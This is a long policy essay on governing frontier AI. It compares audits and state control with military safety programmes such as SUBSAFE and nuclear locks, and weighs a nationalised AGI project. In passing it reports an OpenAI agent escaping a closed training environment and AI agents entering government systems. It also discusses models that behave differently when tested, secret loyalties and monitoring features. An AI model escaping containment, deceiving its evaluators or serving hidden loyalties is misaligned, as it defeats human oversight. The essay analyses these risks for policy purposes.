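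The American framework is voluntary and concerns access to models before release, so it would not obviously have helped Australia. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. But it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to California's emergency services. A minor break-in abroad could easily fall outside that definition. A more useful rule would require developers to tell a government within days if an agent has entered its systems, however small the damage.

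### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised to pay for independent audits, give their boards a role in oversight and set up internal controls, which include monitoring what their models can do. The promises are "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), which means that no court can enforce them. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

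The Accord covers some of what pre-release tests miss. An auditor can examine a company year-round, including models it uses internally and never releases, and could discover that staff took three months to report a break-in. Audits also don't depend on an agency that wants to buy the model.

The value of the outside audits will depend on who carries them out and what they check. *Reuters* reported on 3 December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, while the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from a strict answer, but financial auditing had the same weakness because companies chose and paid their auditors. Congress did not create a public board to inspect the firms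 that audit listed companies until 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Accord's auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply, and their clients can replace them.

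## How safe military and state technology programmes have been

Governments' record shows that state ownership alone doesn't make a technology safe. Some people think the state should take charge of AI safety itself, because auditors whom a developer chooses and pays are a weak check. They can point to dangerous machines that governments have run well, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines. But governments have also dropped hydrogen bombs by accident, exposed their own citizens to radioactive iodine and lied about an anthrax leak.

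### What the Navy certifies

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that this didn't delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the ship's joints would have been substandard.

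One or more of the submarine's pipe joints probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice seems to have blocked the air pipes. The shipyard had evidence of bad joints before the dive, but it had tested them only as far as the schedule allowed.

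Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Engineers draw a boundary around every part on which this depends, and the Navy certifies the design, materials, workmanship and testing of everything inside it. The Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed record of a weld and its test result, and won't certify even good work without it. Anyone who later opens a system inside the boundary must document the work and restore it to its certified condition.

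Three separate offices take part in the decision to certify. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the requirements and decides on exceptions, and the safety office audits the work. Any of them can stop the certification until a problem is resolved. A programme manager who is running late therefore can't waive a requirement to save time.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the 16 were early boats or sank during the world wars. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven more by 2003. One of the three burned and another sank after a collision, so stricter rules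 on piping might not have saved them.

SUBSAFE also deteriorated. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy gave the audit office more independence in 1985. Staff now have annual training in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, manages the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) credits it with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is a very good record, but it is statistically consistent with a true rate of one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years. The director serves for at least eight years, so can outlast most officials who want something done quickly. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if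 nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to look for its faults.

### Why NASA did worse

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not authorise them.

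After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office without giving it that authority. NASA had safety staff and detailed rules, but the shuttle programme still controlled both the engineering and the safety work, and its manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule. Much of the money for safety work also continued to come from the programmes that the safety staff were supposed to check.

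The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that an independent technical authority should own the safety requirements and decide on waivers, as in the Navy. It also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded organisation that checks Air Force rockets before launch and has no stake in the schedule. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, though the rockets and their makers also differed, so the checks can't account for the whole gap. NASA and the Navy are both part of the government, and the board attributed much of the difference between them to who had the authority to refuse.

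### Bombs that must always and never go off

Nuclear states want weapons that always explode on command and never at any other time. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits this formulation to the journalist Eric Schlosser and notes that the two aims can conflict. The earliest bombs were fairly safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which kept the nuclear material permanently inside. These were ready to use immediately, but an accident could now set off a complete bomb.

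The Joint Chiefs of Staff called that risk a "negligible factor" in 1958, and a briefing for President Eisenhower put it close to zero. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) contrasts these assurances with a 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts. Its author thought that absolute safety was impossible as long as the military wanted weapons ready to use, and that designers had to work with probabilities.

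One protection was "one-point safety". An implosion bomb sets off explosives all around its nuclear core at almost the same instant, which squeezes the core evenly. A fire or crash is more likely to set them off at a single point. Designers therefore arrange the weapon so that a detonation starting at one point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Some early American designs did not meet this standard.

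One-point safety is no help if the weapon's own circuits send a proper firing signal. Later weapons guard against this by enclosing the critical circuits behind two "strong links", switches that close only on a specific signal. "Weak links" are parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon dead. If each strong link has one chance in a thousand of failing in an accident, both will fail one time in a million, provided that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the first link's failures has a cause that also defeats the second. The combined risk is then

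0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. The second link still removes about 99 per cent of the risk, but even this small shared weakness makes a double failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the links failed independently.

An accident in January 1961 had exposed a much larger shared weakness. A B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the aircraft twisted, it pulled out one bomb's safety pin. While the bomb fell, its generator started, its pressure switches detected the descent, its parachute opened and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. A single switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. Most of the other safeguards were meant to check that the bomb had left the aircraft, and it had, so one event defeated nearly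 all of them.

Wellerstein quotes Sandia engineers as saying that switches of this kind had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents. The second bomb was further from exploding, but its switch was more alarming. The National Security Archive explains that the impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

The Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for another seven years. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, and another crashed on the ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, though neither caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon stopped these flights only after the Thule crash (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

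A new standard then allowed a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found they couldn't show whether the existing weapons met it, or even work out how unsafe they were. Senior officials pointed out that no weapon had gone off by accident and ordered more studies. Sandia then named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979, but the laboratory was still worried about the same four types when it reviewed the history several years later.

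### Fourteen years to fit the locks

In late 1960, members of a congressional committee inspecting NATO bases found an aircraft on a German runway with live American nuclear weapons and a German pilot at the controls. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb. Support grew after the inspection for permissive action links, which are coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

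President Kennedy halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to the European allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. This was a reasonable objection, since a soldier without the code can't fire even when he should. Their resistance may also have been partly personal. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of the resistance to generals who disliked Kennedy and thought the order showed that he distrusted them. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had recommended the locks, warned against fitting them to every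 weapon system before anyone had experience using them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility study.

In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. The Pentagon finished fitting them about two years later, 14 years after President Kennedy ordered them. The armed forces had come to accept the locks partly because they made it easier to disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. The safety measure progressed faster once it also had a military use.

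Some locks may have provided little protection in practice. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had used eight zeros as the Minuteman code from 1962 to 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon denied this. Under the missile's 1973 manual, crews were to leave the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions. That fits part of Blair's account, but the switches could have been left at zeros even if the code was different.

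### Harm to the neighbours

The Hanford plant in Washington State began making plutonium for American bombs in 1944. To extract it, workers dissolved used reactor fuel, which released radioactive iodine. The simplest precaution was to let the fuel sit first, because this form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days and only about 0.04 per cent is left after 90 days. But the government wanted plutonium urgently, and in the early years Hanford often processed fuel after a much shorter wait. According to estimates in a later official reconstruction, the plant released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine, most of it in 1945.

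In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still contained a quarter of its radioactive iodine. The experiment, called the Green Run, was meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned about it in 1986, when the Department of Energy released the documents. A federal study later found no clear link between the estimated doses and thyroid disease, so the effect on health is uncertain, but the plant clearly damaged the environment. Hanford still has 177 underground tanks built for radioactive waste, and dozens have leaked or probably leaked. The agency that set the plant's production targets was also responsible for its safety.

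The Soviet Union did worse. In April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 patients had been in the first week of April. They found that most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Farm animals had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely did so again that month. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility that day.

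Former participants in the Soviet programme said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that the machines then ran for several hours. At least 66 people died, and the true number may be much higher, since the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Secrecy probably added to the deaths. Doctors didn't confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, and by the end of that day at least 21 of the patients whom Meselson and colleagues list had died. With a prompt warning from the facility, hospitals could have started the right treatment sooner.

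Official denial also misled capable outsiders. Matthew Meselson told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992, but a Russian general was still denying it in 1998. After the accident, the Soviet government continued the work and built a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain three times as lethal.

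### Good organisation or good luck?

Two schools of thought disagree about how far organisations can prevent such accidents. High-reliability theory came from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with few accidents. It holds that strong leadership, backups, constant training and freedom for front-line staff to act can make up for human error. Normal-accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that some accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and trouble spreads faster than people can respond.

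In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories by examining American nuclear forces. These forces had plenty of money and leaders who dreaded an accident, so they should have been an easy case for high-reliability theory. Sagan instead found a long series of close calls, and organisations that hid failures or reinterpreted them as successes.

Thule is one of his best examples of a backup that created a new danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling over the base's early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had silenced the station. The B-52 on this mission crashed. If it had hit the radar, headquarters could have lost contact with the aircraft and the station at once, which would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

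Todd La Porte, one of the reliability researchers, objected that his group had described how some organisations avoid accidents and had never promised that good management could prevent them all. Defenders of the nuclear forces can also reply that no American weapon has ever exploded by accident, and that the last switch worked at Goldsboro. But this record is weak evidence that the risk was tiny. Even with a 1 per cent chance of an accidental explosion every year, a country would have a 67 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without one.

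The weapons record fits Sagan's theory better, since the official assurances of 1958 proved wrong by a wide margin within three years. The submarine record suggests that his pessimism does not apply everywhere, because the Navy reorganised after an accident and then lost far fewer ships. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories. It wanted NASA to believe that it could prevent accidents, but also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and can cause failures.

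### What separates the cases

In the safer programmes, engineers who did not report to the people pushing for speed could stop the work. These programmes also studied their failures and changed their designs slowly enough that the lessons still applied.

| Programme | Independent technical authority | Power to halt work | Learning from failures | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy submarines after 1963 | Yes | Yes | Compulsory training | Slow |
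| Nuclear weapons, 1958–1976 | Laboratories mainly advised | Limited | Partial, and often secret | Fast after sealed pits |
| Space shuttle | No | Weak | Informal | Slow |
| Hanford in the 1940s | No | Weak | Secret until the 1980s | Fast |
| Sverdlovsk | No sign of one | No sign of it | Denial | Little known |

Five cases can't prove that these conditions caused the results, but the shuttle does show that a slowly changing design isn't enough to make a programme safe. The programmes also differ in who is at risk. A submarine's designers and senior managers often go on its sea trials, whereas most of the people endangered by Hanford and Compound 19 had no say in how they were run. Frontier AI is closer to Hanford in this respect, because many of the people a model could harm have no connection with its developer or its military users.

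The Navy's independent technical authority would be hard to copy for AI. Its engineers can overrule a shipbuilder because they wrote the requirements and know submarines as well as the builder does. Most experts on frontier models work for the developers, and the Pentagon has cut its test office. The Aerospace Corporation is a more promising precedent. It had about 2,200 technical staff and followed each Air Force rocket from design requirements to post-launch review. A similar body for AI would need access to models during training and high enough salaries to recruit people from the developers.

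The US government already has some power to halt a release, and used it to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. But it acted three days after the launch and without a published standard, whereas SUBSAFE keeps a submarine from diving until it meets written requirements. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board also reverses the Navy's arrangement by letting officials whose task is to speed things up waive testing rules. Halting a model's release also protects less than keeping an uncertified submarine in harbour, because a finished model is already worth stealing and its developer may already be using it.

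Frontier AI compares best with the worst state programmes in how it learns from failures. OpenAI has published cases of its agents misbehaving, and engineers can often replay a software failure, which they couldn't do with the loss of Thresher. Lessons don't necessarily have to be public. The Navy kept much of its Thresher inquiry secret until a lawsuit led it to begin releasing the records in 2020, but its builders and crews had learned from the accident long before, because they all worked to one customer's rules. AI developers are rivals, so a secret lesson may never reach the next company that needs it, and the order to CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations makes this more likely.

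Of the conditions that have helped keep military programmes safe, slow design change is the one that frontier AI most clearly lacks. The nearest parallel is the sealed-pit nuclear bomb, a new design for which the old precaution of keeping the parts separate no longer worked. The United States took about ten years, and had several accidents, before it set a new safety standard. Frontier developers replace their models within months. The Navy can recertify the affected system after repairing a pipe, but further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the engineers did not intend to change. Unlike a weld, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

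The comparison between nuclear locks and a model's refusals also fails. A permissive action link can permanently disable a stolen bomb if the thief tampers with it, and the thief has only one bomb to try. Someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies, experiment on them and train away the refusals.

A narrower form of SUBSAFE could still work for the equipment around a model, which changes more slowly than the model does. Before every new installation, the government could require evidence that the access controls, network isolation, activity logs and shutdown mechanisms each work. The Navy's programme likewise assumes that water may get in and certifies that the submarine can recover. A certificate for AI equipment would not cover the quality of the model's advice, just as SUBSAFE does not cover a submarine's weapons.

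## Whether the state should direct or run frontier development

Certifying the equipment around a model would not stop a developer from building a more dangerous one. A government that wanted to decide when a dangerous capability first exists (C) would need power over training itself. Proposals for state control range from security rules, which would barely slow developers, to a single national project that would replace all private frontier development.

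### What each form of control could stop

| Form of control | What a government could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for model weights | Careless storage and some thefts | All training and releases |
| Required reporting | Nothing directly, but officials would know what was coming | All training and releases |
| Mandatory tests before release | The release of a model that fails | Training, and the developer's own use of the model |
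| Part ownership | Whatever the government's votes as a shareholder allow | Work at other companies |
| Emergency production powers | Private work that competes with government orders | Work that needs none of the same resources |
| Control of computing power | Large training runs | Small runs and research into cheaper methods |
| Centralised project | All frontier training in the country | Development abroad |

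A US executive order in October 2023 required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to run any particular test, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

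In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control, and for a government power to block models that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power would delay high-stakes use but not C.

Trump has also shown interest in the government owning part of the industry. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that a partnership with the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". A shareholding would give the government votes in the companies, but also a financial reason to want them to grow quickly.

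The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives the president emergency powers to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control how they distribute scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the act to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalisation without a change of owner, though it is doubtful that the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Officials who can direct a developer can also remove precautions as easily as they can add them. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic because he wanted to remove limits on Claude.

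Controlling computing power affects C more directly, because a frontier training run needs a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity. But a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations would then delay the capability by only about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary research.

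### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the developers and cloud companies might join it more or less willingly and work for the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The government had not publicly started such a programme by early December 2026. Its Genesis Mission works with several developers, which continue to compete.

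The argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American firms and could guard its model weights as closely as the state guards its other secrets. That security would preserve the country's lead over China, and the project could then use part of that lead to work on safety.

To end the domestic race, the government would have to absorb or shut out every American developer near the frontier, and stop teams inside its own project from racing each other. In 2026, other developers accepted military terms that Anthropic had refused, which supports the claim that competition does harm. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a statement that July asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

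But competition also did some good. Researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought call this a race to the top. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argue that regulation could reduce the bad effects of competition while keeping the good ones.

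### Keeping the weights safe

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre helps protect model weights from theft. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief can copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes nine days, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing it. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, but as part of a set of protections it designed mainly against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources.

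States are harder to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. They thought a company could not withstand the most capable states without government help. Anthropic postponed a training run partly to improve its security, which suggests that even a rich developer still had work to do in late 2026. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows how often states have tried to steal weights, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

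Merging frontier developers into one project would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose that five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent if the thefts are independent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project with the same protection. But Hadshar and Davidson expect a national project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier. If its risk rose to 41 per cent, the merger would not have reduced the chance of a theft. They conclude that centralisation would probably stop weaker thieves from getting weights but might not stop China. The government could also give several companies the same protection, so the need for security is a stronger argument for state help than for a merger.

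### What a nine-month lead buys

Suppose an American project working at full speed could build a dangerous capability in 18 months, China would need 27, and American officials want to finish at least three months ahead. The project could then pause just short of the capability and use six months of its nine-month lead for safety. The table changes one or two of these invented conditions at a time.

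| What happens | Lead before any pause | Months spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| All goes as planned | 9 | 6 |
| China works an eighth faster | 6 | 3 |
| China works half as fast again | 0 | 0 |
| China steals the nearly finished model and needs a month to catch up | 1 | 0 |
| Officials agree to spend only a third of the available time | 9 | 2 |
| Pooled computing power saves the project three months | 12 | 9 |
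| The same, but China works a fifth faster | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Pooling the companies' computing power doesn't change the date by which the project must finish, though it seems to add three months for safety. If China arrives in month 27, the deadline is month 24, however fast the Americans work. A faster project reaches the edge of the dangerous capability sooner and waits there longer, which can still help because researchers learn more from a nearly dangerous model than from a weaker one. But if the effort makes China hurry, the deadline moves earlier, from month 24 to month 19½ in the last row.

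The plan also needs the weights to stay secure, China to show restraint and the officials to stay patient. If the first has an 80 per cent chance and the other two have 50 per cent each, the project has a one in five chance of getting its full six months. That assumes the chances are independent, but a project that alarms Beijing makes both theft and a Chinese speed-up more likely.

Nobody has yet seen how China would respond to a national American project, but there is better evidence on how Americans respond to Chinese progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that R1's performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Officials who mistake a rival's predictable progress for a sudden leap may think they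 have no lead that would let them slow down.

Officials who know their country is ahead may still refuse to give up any of that lead for safety. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing because he did not want to hinder the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a project created to beat China would be especially hard to stop at the crucial time. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao makes a similar comparison with the Manhattan Project and fears that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate catastrophic risks. The suspension of Fable shows that the administration will sometimes stop a company's product, but stopping its own project would be harder. Companies gave up time voluntarily that autumn. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September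 after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment.

The country would also have the nine months in the example whether it had one project or five. A law that required every American developer to stop at the same point would give them the same six months without a merger, if they obeyed it.

### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, and asks how to make a centralised project safer if it happens. The paper proposes seven features, informed by "semi-structured interviews" with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the researcher starts with a set of topics and can follow up on the answers. The paper doesn't give the number of experts, their names or the questions, so readers can't tell how much support each feature had. The proposals are best read as one researcher's design, with precedents from other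 dangerous industries.

Two of the features are meant to bring bad news to the people in charge. Under *information escalation*, technical teams would report every few months, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could also object through a protected channel, where a representative would keep them anonymous. Urgent warnings would follow the example of CRITIC, a US government system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Under *audit and risk monitoring*, one team would check whether the safety methods work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

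*Pause protocols* would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so it could not manipulate them, would carry out the halt. Whoever called for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

*Board oversight* would give the final say on resuming work to a board of civilian technical experts, authorized by an act of Congress. Developers would have to present a safety case before training, after pretraining, before internal use and before each expansion of a model's access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board could approve a safety case only by a supermajority.

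The remaining features deal with rivals and with AI that does research. A *geopolitics division* would track foreign progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup inside the project. It would be separate from the builders because those who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate the enemy's progress. A *verification project* would develop ways to check an international agreement, including chips that block banned computations. The *automated research plan* would limit how much AI may speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

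The design would give staff and experts more power to stop development than they have at any frontier developer today. A project that followed these rules would probably have to pause for a long time, a drawback Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than people. Its political sponsors would then have to defend an expensive national project while it was paused. A board created by Congress would be harder to override than the Pentagon's own testing rules, which Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive, but a later Congress could still weaken it.

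### Too much power in one place

Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress how uncertain they are. A single project would have no domestic competitor to expose its misconduct or to sell similar AI to everyone else. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be. They worry in particular about secret loyalties, where somebody trains a model to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve its official users. Rival experts might detect this, but a single project might have nobody both able and willing to look.

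A government could design checks against such abuse, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly could reverse this policy, because it would have no rivals to take its customers if it stopped selling its best product. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a satisfactory plan for stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

The dispute over Claude is a small example of the protection competition offers. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use its model on bulk data about Americans. The protection was limited, since the Pentagon soon found other suppliers, but the refusal made the issue public. In a single state project, the question might have stayed inside the government.

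Supporters of public ownership reply that power is already concentrated in companies that nobody elected. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, observing that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety or security. Ackerman is right that voters have little control over the companies. But merging the companies with the government would remove the limits each now places on the other, and voters would need some other way to find out what the merged project was doing.

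Classification would make that difficult. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A merger would remove Anthropic's commercial reason for secrecy, but officials would have a national security reason instead, and could classify even the existence of an assessment. Inspectors with security clearances could still examine the project, as they do nuclear weapons plants, but outside researchers could not check their work.

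### A project that invites sabotage

In the nine-month example, China can respond only by working faster or stealing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would also try to stop the project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that expects a rival to gain lasting dominance through AI has a strong reason to act first. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically attack power plants or data centres if those failed.

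A Manhattan Project for AI would be especially provocative, because huge data centres are visible to satellites and a national project makes its aim obvious. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would prefer that each side know the other could disrupt a bid for dominance, so that neither attempts one. They suggest making the likely steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want strong security for chips and weights, which a government can demand without taking over the companies.

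For this deterrence to work, each state must notice a dangerous project in time, be able to damage it, and convince the other that it would do so. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Progress in AI may come from a better method that satellites cannot detect, and a developer with backup copies can resume training elsewhere after losing a data centre. An alarmed government might also attack a project that was years from success.

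No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run to stop a rival, so the theory is untested in practice. Models like Claude Mythos Preview have made software flaws easier to find and exploit, which probably makes covert sabotage easier too. Sabotage would delay C, but it would not necessarily give researchers useful time, because a project under attack would have to spend its time on repairs and would have more reason to hide its work and hurry.

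### Agreed limits and how to measure them

In late 2026, developers proposed a less drastic way to gain time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

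OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November as a first step towards shared standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures.

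Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with company figures and an offer to work on shared measures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to using it alone as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives some of Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with an index of overall capability.

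| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

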